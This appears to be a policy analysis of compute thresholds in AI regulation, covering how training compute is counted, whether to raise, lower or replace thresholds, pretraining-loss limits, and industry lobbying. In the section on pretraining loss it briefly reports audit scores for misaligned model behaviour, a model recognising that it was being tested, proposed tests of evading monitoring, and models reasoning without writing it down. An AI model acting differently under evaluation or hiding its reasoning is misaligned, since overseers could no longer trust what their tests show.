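The legislature foresaw part of this. It acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The findings don't mention large companies whose frontier models need less compute, the problem that arose first.

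### What counts as training compute

Counting a model's training compute was simple when one large run, called pretraining, produced nearly all of the model's abilities. When the EU AI Act was being drafted, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of the total, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind. Several other uses of compute now matter, and the laws treat them differently.

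In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the student DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Suppose a teacher takes 3 × 10^26 operations and its student takes 4 × 10^25. SB 53 counts a model's original training run and any later changes, so the student's total would be below the 10^26 threshold.

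Adding the teacher's full compute would go too far the other way, since even a tiny student would count as a frontier model. New York's original bill compromised by covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. That dollar figure would also need updating as chips became cheaper. Another option is to count only the compute the teacher uses to produce the outputs the student learns from, but this omits the compute used to train the teacher, which is most of the reason those outputs are good.

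Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. According to Epoch AI, generating this text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which used an unusually large amount of it. The EU counts this compute. Epoch AI says Biden's order did not, and SB 53's list doesn't mention it. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in training and another quarter of that to generate synthetic data would cross the 10^26 threshold only if both were counted, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^26.

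Any rule that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data must specify how much of it to count. Developers also use models to check, filter and rewrite data, and may reuse the results for several models. Counting all of that compute toward every model would count the same operations repeatedly.

SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, so the main difficulty is how to weight it in the compute total. A simple sum counts its operations the same as those in pretraining. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same model and had extra training in reasoning. That training likely took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent. Some of the gain came from o1 doing more reasoning before answering. Using the same compute for more pretraining would have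 changed almost nothing.

Epoch AI also found that compute for this stage was growing tenfold every three to five months, and expected it might soon make up most of the total. That would push many models over a fixed threshold again. It hasn't yet done so for most Claude models, judging by McCandlish's figure, which includes compute from this stage.

The boundaries of the stage are also unclear. Developers often train separate "reward models" to score the answers, and existing laws don't specify whether that compute counts. A new definition could easily include it, but a regulator would have to revise the definition each time developers found another good use for compute.

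California's SB 53 counts later training toward the original run's total, so a minor update can push a model over the threshold. Microsoft complained of the same problem in the EU's rules. But California handles updates by other companies better, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that makes a small change to somebody else's very large model therefore doesn't take on the original developer's duties.

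Epoch AI argues that a regulator could account for better pretraining algorithms by updating the threshold periodically, but that this isn't enough because the mix of methods is also changing. The Treasury solved a similar problem with the cash threshold by making banks add up a day's transactions. Lawmakers have a harder task with compute because researchers don't yet know how much each kind contributes.

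Training compute is still a useful measure because developers know roughly how much a model will use in advance, and an auditor can check the records afterward. The most capable models will also probably still come from developers near the top in spending, as Epoch AI says. This supports using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but gives less support to a law that excludes every model below the threshold from examination.

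### Federal bills

No federal law appears to have overridden the state thresholds by early December 2026, though several proposals would. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee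 this Summer* (2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October and would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The compute threshold alone would cover more companies over time, as Sacks suggests, because more start-ups will be able to afford 10^25 operations as chips get cheaper. A revenue test like SB 53's would exclude most of them.

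A lower threshold also doesn't make a bill strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

If Congress adopted a compute threshold but left state laws in place, California's threshold would not change automatically. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with a federal definition where that fits the act's purposes, but the legislature would still have to vote on any change.

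## Raising, lowering or replacing a training-compute threshold

Regulators have good reasons both to raise and to lower a training-compute threshold. Training runs keep getting larger, so a fixed threshold stops singling out the most advanced models unless regulators raise it. But algorithms also keep improving, so developers can train more capable models without reaching the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Inflation, by contrast, is only a reason to raise the $10,000 cash threshold.

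### How far apart the two answers are

Suppose a law initially sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations. In Epoch AI's main scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. The central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. After t years, the threshold would have to rise to 10^26 × 4.6^t to keep pace with the largest run, but fall to 10^26 / 6^t to keep covering the same capability.

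| Years | Keeps pace with the largest run | Keeps covering the same capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 28 |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 760 |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 21,000 |

Both rates are uncertain. The growth forecast dates from 2025 and relies on outsiders' estimates of training compute. Kaplan says these estimates have typically been too high for Anthropic's models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put growth at about fourfold a year since 2010. But even with fourfold growth and only threefold efficiency gains each year, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 144 after two years.

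Leaving the threshold at 10^26 operations keeps it in line with neither the largest training runs nor a fixed level of capability. After two years, it is 21 times lower relative to the largest run, and a model trained just below it can be as capable as one that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start.

### Frontier or fixed danger

The right direction depends on whether a law is aimed at the most advanced models or at a fixed level of danger.

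The case for moving the threshold with the frontier is that regulators have limited staff and new dangers should appear first in the most advanced models, which nobody has much experience with. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against using compute to track a particular level of capability, because efficiency gains make that increasingly difficult.

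A threshold that followed the largest training runs would exempt later, cheaper models with the same dangerous abilities as earlier ones. At the chip price in the SB 1047 example, 10^26 operations cost about $143 million. Sixfold annual gains would cut the cost of matching that model to about $4 million in two years. If the original could help someone make a biological weapon, so could the cheaper one, and many more developers could afford to build it.

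Heim and Koessler give several reasons why raising the threshold might still be right. Experience may show that the covered models pose little risk, or society may get better at dealing with attacks and failures. Rules also become more burdensome as they reach developers with less money. These reasons depend on evidence about harm and cost, so they don't justify raising the threshold automatically whenever a developer trains a larger model.

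A law aimed at a fixed level of danger avoids exempting models that are still dangerous, but it soon covers a very large number of models. The first version of GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results using the method of Ho and colleagues. By the end of 2025, about 75 other models and versions on Epoch AI's list had scored higher, including Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download. If GPT-4's abilities were dangerous, a regulator would now have to supervise all of these models, even those whose copies nobody can recall.

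Lawmakers would also have to know which capability was dangerous in the first place, and Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain this is.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators can use a crude proxy if it only determines which models they examine first. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crossed the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needed. The regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, but the developer should be able to drop any that proved unnecessary. Most AI rules would not depend on compute.

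Some supporters of training-compute thresholds accept that capability tests, risk estimates and compute adjusted for efficiency are all better proxies for danger than training compute. Their case for using training compute is mainly practical. A developer can estimate it before training, and the calculation takes little effort. Using more compute also costs more, so small developers mostly escape the rules. Cutting compute to avoid the threshold generally makes the model less capable.

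Outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure too, though this gets harder as the threshold falls. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year. A project of that size is hard to hide. But 2.8 × 10^24 operations, the capability-based threshold after two years, would need fewer than 300 chips for a year.

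If compute is only a first filter, it makes sense to set the threshold fairly low. The developer of a harmless model above it has to submit a notification and do some testing, while a dangerous model below it may not be examined at all. A low threshold works best if the initial duties are light. The EU and California require more than notification from developers above their thresholds, so covering harmless models is more burdensome there.

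Some of Heim and Koessler's reasoning is now out of date. They wanted to count only pretraining compute because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler cited evidence that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

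Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws relied on ever-larger pretraining runs while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before answering. A compute threshold can still work as a filter if regulators revise what it counts, but its accuracy depends on how well they keep up with changes in method.

### The Joint Research Centre framework

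Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which proposes a broader count. Erben and colleagues would include, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, then allow specific exclusions. They were part of a pool of 15 outside experts who advised the Commission between September 2024 and June 2025, but their recommendations are not the Commission's official position.

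The study's framework starts with a policy decision about which models the threshold should cover. Regulators and expert groups would then keep assessing whether the threshold still covered those models, and adjust it at regular reviews. Because the study recommends covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models, the threshold would normally rise as training runs grew.

Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run, so a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover about as many models as the study behind this recommendation suggests. About 30 models were above the EU threshold in April 2025, so by that study's standard the threshold was too low before the Commission began enforcing it.

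The reviews would need reliable figures from developers. The study proposes that a provider notify the Commission when it commits resources to pretraining, before the run begins. The provider could estimate its compute from the chips it uses and how long they run, or from the size of the model and its training data. Regulators could compare the two estimates to catch errors and false declarations. They could also protect whistleblowers and monitor large computing clusters to find undeclared runs.

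The main weakness is that the models with the most training compute may no longer be the most advanced. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now learn from synthetic data and use more compute when they answer. Anthropic's later disclosure that some of its frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations suggests that this problem is already serious. Developers also update models so often that it is hard to say when one becomes a new model.

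They also write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. This is a good argument for regular reviews, though it suggests that one a year may be too few.

### Six ways to update the rule

| Rule | Data needed | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled expert review | Training compute, test results, evidence of harm | Mostly developers, and regulators if developers must report | Reviews can be late or depend on what companies disclose |
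| Index to the largest runs | Training compute of the largest models | A few developers, who usually keep it secret | Follows the size of runs, even if capability grows without it |
| Fixed rank or share of models | Comparable figures for every model | Nobody has a complete set | Coverage depends on what rivals release |
| Compute corrected for efficiency | Experiments that compare training methods | Each developer | Estimates of efficiency vary widely |
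| Capability tests | Results for the trained model | Developers and the evaluators they admit | Results arrive after much of the training |
| Developer's size or spending | Revenue, research budgets, computing bills | Companies, auditors and cloud providers | Misses small developers with capable models |

Scheduled reviews allow people to weigh reasons for raising or lowering the threshold, which a formula can't do. But even if yearly reviews happen on time, the threshold just before each one would be 4.6 times too low if it is meant to follow the largest training run, or six times too high if it is meant to follow capability. Reviews every six months would reduce these errors to factors of about 2.1 and 2.4. A law could also specify a new threshold that takes effect if the reviewers miss their deadline.

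Regulators could index the threshold to the largest training run, for example by setting it at one-tenth of that run's compute. Statistical offices publish nominal GDP, but none publishes the size of the largest training run. A single company could also raise the threshold for everyone with one unusually large run. If that run used 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt. If Kaplan is right about future training runs, the index could also stall while models kept improving.

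**Fixed rank or share.** A rule could regulate the ten highest-scoring models, but Epoch AI's list at the end of 2025 shows how arbitrary that cutoff can be. Six of the top ten models came from OpenAI, two from Google and one each from Anthropic and xAI. The next ten added models from three Chinese companies, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. A company could therefore push its rivals out of the regulated group by releasing many versions of its best model. OpenAI's o3 was tenth with 146.8, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 146.4. The uncertainty range for each score was at least five points wide, so the list can't reliably show which of the two was more capable. If the rule covered the top 10 percent instead, publishing more weak models would enlarge the regulated group.

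**Compute corrected for efficiency.** This rule multiplies a model's training compute by the improvement in algorithms since a base year:

effective compute = training compute × r^t

Suppose a developer uses 10^25 operations two years after the base year. If efficiency triples each year (r = 3), the effective compute is 9 × 10^25, just below a threshold of 10^26. If r = 6, it is 3.6 × 10^26, well above the threshold. The best estimates don't show which rate is right. A single rate for the whole industry would also understate the capability of models from unusually efficient developers, and Anthropic believes it is one. A separate rate for each developer would depend on that developer's private experiments, and the developer would have a reason to play down its progress.

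**Capability tests** come closest to measuring the danger, but good ones are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a biological-weapons test in which novices simulate the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. Developers also choose which capabilities count as intolerable in their own safety frameworks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governance proposals gave them.

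General benchmark scores are cheaper, but companies can calculate them differently. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to the online notes *Epoch AI*. A fixed score would also need recalibration if the law was aimed at the frontier, because the best public score grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years Epoch AI measured as in the two years before. Capability tests are more useful for deciding what to do about a model that a simpler filter has already flagged.

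Regulators could replace a training-compute threshold with a test based on the developer's size or spending. Revenue is easy to audit and doesn't depend on how a developer trains its models. A test based on a developer's total research compute would also count the experiments that make later training runs more efficient. But either test would miss a small company that built a dangerous model for $4 million.

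A law's coverage depends on how it combines developer size with training compute. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers that have both large revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If either condition were enough, the law would also cover frontier-level models that large companies trained with less compute, and very large models from small companies. It would cover many harmless models too, so the initial duties would have to be light.

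### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that avoids part of the conflict between raising and lowering the threshold. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and other later training. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

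loss = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability the model gave to each correct token)

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e^loss when the loss uses natural logarithms. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens each time.

A developer with better algorithms can reach a lower loss with the same compute, so a threshold based on loss would not need a separate correction for algorithmic efficiency. Kaplan agrees that loss reflects capability much better than total training compute does, according to 机器之心. Loss also doesn't level off as ordinary benchmarks do when models start answering nearly every question correctly.

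Pachocki proposed that developers voluntarily agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He expects new "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November.

That range may be close. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the recent rate and almost a year and a half at the earlier one. The acceleration could partly be a measurement artifact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of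 Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges testing the models on a small amount of text.

Kaplan's reply in December praised loss as a research tool but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

The best-supported is that loss misses what models learn in reinforcement learning. The figures for OpenAI's own models, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, also reports, show how much this matters:

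| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. o3 also ranks above GPT-4.5 on the public index, so this result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A threshold based on loss would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

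Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how they finish pretraining, or train the model partly for something other than predicting the next token, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers would give up almost nothing by doing this. Faking a poor result on a general capability index is harder, because the developer would have to release a worse product or lie about its tests.

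Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how a developer could get around a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it would give the correct token zero probability. They think auditors would catch such an obvious trick. Subtler changes would be harder to judge, since a developer might have a legitimate reason to use a new training method.

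Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model of the four tested, scored 2.67 for misaligned behavior (lower is better), compared with 2.79 for Opus 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 and 3.19 for Haiku 5.5. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger base models are harder to monitor because they can do more reasoning without writing it down.

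A law would also need a common way to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2, a model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, while one that splits it in two has a loss of 0.6 per token. The companies also use different test texts, so Anthropic's figure of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 doesn't mean that it predicts text better than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a figure of 0.761. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test. That body would have to keep the text secret so that developers couldn't train on it, and measure loss per character instead of per token.

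Larsen and colleagues support a temporary limit despite these problems, as long as a reasonable third party oversees it. They worry that developers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, then improve their models very quickly once it ended. This matters less for a threshold that only triggers reporting or testing, because developers could keep training.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability score taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

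For a reporting law, loss would work better as an additional reason to examine a model than as a replacement for compute. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but o3 shows that a model with a high loss can still be capable. Developers also can't measure loss until pretraining is under way, whereas they can estimate compute in advance. The law could therefore require notification based on planned compute, and also cover any model whose measured loss fell below a set level, even if its compute was below the threshold.

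## Who controls recalibration, and how lobbying shapes it

The six cases differ in who can change the threshold and in who benefits when nobody does.

| Case | Who decides | What triggers a change | If nobody acts | Who gains from inaction | Past changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantities | The agency, with expert advice and money from member states | A recommendation from its advisory group | The figures stay | Plant operators and the governments that fund inspections | None since the late 1970s |
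| US bank asset thresholds | Congress for some, the banking agencies for others | A new law or rule, or an index for some FDIC thresholds | Growth pushes more banks over the fixed ones | People who want stricter rules | Up |
| Surcharge on the largest US banks | The Federal Reserve | A new rule, or GDP growth each year under the 2026 proposal | Scores rise with the economy | People who want banks to hold more capital | None yet, but the Fed has proposed a cut |
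| Exported computers and chips | The president and the Commerce Department, with a waiting period in Congress for computers | New products, industry requests, agreements with allies | The limits cover more ordinary products | Foreign competitors, and officials who want a larger lead over China | Computer limits up; chip rules tighter in 2023, partly looser in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission's view that a change is necessary | The threshold stays at 10^25 | Developers of capable models just below it | None |
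| US states and South Korea | Legislatures in California and New York; the president and cabinet in South Korea | A new law or decree | The threshold stays at 10^26 | Developers of capable models just below it | None |

The evidence partly supports the idea that industry gets the updates it wants. Congress, the FDIC and several presidents raised thresholds that companies called outdated, and the IAEA never lowered a figure that critics called too high. But the Fed left its surcharge coefficients unchanged for a decade and the Commission has kept its 10^25 threshold, although large companies wanted both changed. BIS also tightened its chip rules in 2023, against Nvidia's interests.

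### Why outdated rules survive

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Jacob Hacker (2004) argued that American families faced new risks that the old welfare programs didn't cover, even though opponents had repealed few of those programs. He was disputing the common view that the welfare state had come through the previous three decades largely intact.

Hacker and Paul Pierson later gave drift a strict definition, which Callander and Krehbiel (2012) quote in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*. Failure to update a policy counts as drift only if the policy's effects change substantially, policymakers know of alternatives, and the failure results from "pressure from intense minority interests" or a veto. Drift suits opponents who want to avoid attention, because they can weaken a rule without anyone voting to weaken it.

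The IAEA's plutonium figure meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder to establish because the cost to plant operators and member governments was only one of the agency's reasons for keeping the figure. Hacker's account fits the bank thresholds less well. Growth makes those rules stricter, so the people with a reason to block an update are those who want more regulation.

Legislators who index a benefit to inflation give up the chance to win credit by voting to increase it, yet programs with automatic inflation adjustments made up more than a third of the federal budget when Weaver (1988) published *Automatic Government*. Weaver explains that politicians often care more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions than about claiming credit for popular ones.

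Blame avoidance explains some of the politics of bank thresholds. In 2018 Congress voted to raise the main threshold, and Democrats who had backed the bill joined President Trump at a well-publicized signing ceremony, as Roberts (2025) recounts in *Local Dependence*. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, another vote like that looked riskier, and an index lets thresholds rise without one. But few voters know which category a bank is in, so legislators have less blame to avoid than they do with pensions. Senator Britt also publicizes her indexing proposals, so she apparently expects some credit for them. The FDIC's board, which has already adopted an index, is not elected.

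Callander and Krehbiel ask when legislators will let an agency do the updating. In their model, the outcome is the policy plus whatever has changed in the world. Suppose a divided legislature can't pass a new statute. The old statute produces outcome s, a legislator wants outcome m, and the agency wants outcome a. Conditions then shift by γ in one direction or the other, with equal probability. If a legislator's loss is the square of the distance from m, the expected loss over two periods under the fixed statute is

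2(s − m)² + γ²

An agency with full discretion offsets the shift and produces a both times, for a loss of

2(a − m)²

Legislators should tolerate more disagreement with an agency when they expect more change. With m = 0, s = 2 and no change in the world, the legislator accepts only an agency whose preferred outcome is within 2 of her own. If γ = 4, she accepts one up to about 3.5 away.

The EU AI Act seems to fit this argument only in part. Parliament and the Council expected rapid change, so they gave the Commission power over the threshold. In the model, the agency responds immediately and everyone can see what has changed, but the Commission has not changed the threshold in more than two years, and developers know much more than it does about their AI systems. The participants also disagree on whether the threshold should go up or down. Gridlock protects the agency's discretion in the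 model by making it hard for legislators to take back, whereas under the AI Act either Parliament or the Council can revoke it without the other.

In the model, legislators who control the agenda can also use drift to pull policy toward their own preferences, even when a neutral adjustment would be better for everyone as a whole. An outdated threshold lets them propose a much larger change than the drift justifies. The 2018 increase fits this description.

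### Where influence enters

Companies can influence a threshold without arguing about its value, most simply by affecting whether anyone reopens the rule. The campaign against the EU's 10^25 threshold put a possible change on the Commission's agenda, though it hasn't yet produced one. Companies that benefit from an old number have an easier job, since they only need to keep revision off the agenda.

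When a regulator recalibrates a threshold, the choice of base year can matter more than the choice of index. The base year accounts for most of the difference between the Fed's factor of 1.2 for the bank surcharge and the 1.91 that the banks requested.

Interested parties can also influence the index. *The Hidden Politics of 'Affordability'* (Grewal, Reddy and Shah, 2026) describes how capital and labor fought over cost-of-living measures for much of the twentieth century. Statisticians must choose which goods to include, how to weight them and how to handle regional differences. But a bank can do little to change consumer prices or GDP, so banks argue over which of the two to use. An index of AI training runs would be easier to influence, because it would depend on figures that a few developers supply.

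The wording of a one-way clause, which lets a threshold rise but not fall, affects how high the threshold goes. The FDIC's thresholds never fall when prices do. Suppose prices rise 10 percent, fall 10 percent and rise 10 percent again, ending 8.9 percent above the start. Because the FDIC always calculates from the starting value, a $100 million threshold would end at $110 million. If the agency instead added each increase to the latest threshold, it would end at $121 million. A compute threshold that regulators could raise but never lower would cause a bigger problem, because they could not lower it to account for better algorithms.

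The last way to influence recalibration is through the choice of what the threshold measures. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for inference (running a model after training), finds that every existing compute regime bases its duties on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier-level model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute at inference. A developer that relies on these methods can support a 10^26 threshold that looks strict, because it can stay below the threshold as long as lawmakers don't change what it measures.

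### Studies of bank lobbying

Most of the evidence on lobbying over financial rules comes from banking, and it is strongest on access to regulators. In the second year after Dodd-Frank, federal regulators met big banks 560 times and groups favoring reform 81 times, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Big banks dominate Dodd-Frank meetings with regulators* (2012). The ratio rose from less than five to one in the first year to about seven to one in the second, as the remaining rules became more technical. That is a bad sign for thresholds, which are among the most technical rules. But the foundation acknowledges that meetings don't prove influence.

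Lobbying registers miss much of the contact between regulators and outside parties. The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Brian Libgober collected records of 905 meetings with members of the Federal Reserve Board between 2010 and 2018. Of the 6,155 people who met the board about Dodd-Frank, only 953 were registered lobbyists, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

To estimate what access was worth, Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, looked at companies' stock prices in the hours after the Fed announced Dodd-Frank rules. He linked meetings and public comments to abnormal returns, meaning gains beyond what the wider market would predict, in the tens of billions of dollars. Meetings were worth more than comments. An earlier study, Libgober and Carpenter's *Lobbying with Lawyers* (2018), applied a similar method to comments alone.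 The estimated gain for banks that commented was between $3.2 billion and $7 billion, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary, *Can the financial benefit of lobbying be quantified?*

The short time window makes it unlikely that unrelated news explains these gains. However, banks choose which rules to comment on. If a bank comments mainly when it has a lot to gain, its shares might have risen anyway. The studies show that investors thought the rules were good for the banks that commented, but not that lobbying changed the rules.

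*Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019) reviews a study of 47 financial regulation bills that Congress considered between 1999 and 2006. None of the bills that would have tightened regulation became law, compared with 16 percent of those that would have loosened it. The researchers followed the same legislators through successive versions of similar bills, so a legislator's fixed ideology can't explain the results. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying spending was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point rise in the probability that a legislator switched toward deregulation. When lobbyists had previously worked for the legislator, the probability rose by 2.5 points.

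Legislators might have switched positions because lobbyists bought influence, because lobbyists gave them useful information, or because later versions of a bill were better compromises. The last explanation is the weakest because switching did not become systematically more common in later versions. Another study in the review found that banks that lobbied were 44.7 percent less likely to face severe enforcement action. Those banks also took more risk and performed worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had merely persuaded regulators they were sound.

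Roberts studied how House Democrats voted on the 2018 bank law, using each district's bank deposits to measure how much it depended on lending by small or regional banks. Democrats whose districts depended more on small banks were more likely to vote for the bill. Campaign contributions from banks predicted support mainly in districts with many jobs at regional-bank headquarters. In 2015, three Ohio bank chiefs had cited the number of people they employed in the state when they wrote to Senator Sherrod Brown about raising the threshold.

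Money alone explains the law poorly, because the very largest banks had more of it and Democrats still blocked the House bill that would have helped them. The votes don't show how many Democrats wanted a $250 billion threshold, because the bill that contained it also gave relief to small community banks. A Senate staff member told Roberts that this relief was easier to sell to the public, so it may have helped the threshold pass. Mid-sized banks had still lobbied on the bill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Jones Walker, LLP on behalf of Mid-Size bank Coalition* shows that the Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America hired a firm whose listed lobbyist was a former chief of staff of the House Financial Services Committee.

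Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022), in *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk*, studied the law's effects using data from 2015 to early 2020. The large banks that received relief under the law became riskier and contributed more to systemic risk. Their profits and market values rose, and their compliance costs fell. This is useful evidence about the risks of raising a threshold, but not about why Congress raised it.

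### AI companies

AI companies are spending more on politics, but there is little evidence of how much goes toward influencing thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Election spending is much larger. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, reports in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers and investors gave more than $180 million ahead of the midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

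American lobbying reports list the amount spent, the issues and the agencies contacted, but usually not the threshold a company wanted. The German lobby register is more informative because it includes the paper in which Microsoft asked for a threshold of 10^26.

The industry is also divided over regulation. POGO reports that some companies favor more oversight, though it also quotes an advocate of AI regulation who says "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the election spending as a fight between competing visions within the industry. Anthropic's proposal to lower the compute threshold to 10^25 is consistent with that description.

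A study of public comments found no sign that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the citations and checked the results against comments that people had labeled. Adjusted for length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

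Trade associations cited far more legal sources than individual companies, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to their lobby groups. The study measures only what commenters cited, and a company can also influence a regulator through private data or meetings. Tran and colleagues therefore conclude only that public comments alone do little to support the claim of regulatory capture. They also note that industry cited little evidence even though it calls for "evidence-based policymaking."

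### Is a higher threshold a sign of capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when regulators act mainly in the interest of the industry they oversee. The economist George Stigler thought capture was the normal result of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, information gaps and concentrated resources make capture more likely, and that all three are present in AI.

A higher threshold is weak evidence that companies have captured the regulator. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's warning that a rule can match what a group wanted even if the group did not capture the regulator. The companies may be right that the number is out of date. For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as a threshold that should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. On that view, an increase would carry out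 the original plan. Regulators may also want an increase to limit their own workload.

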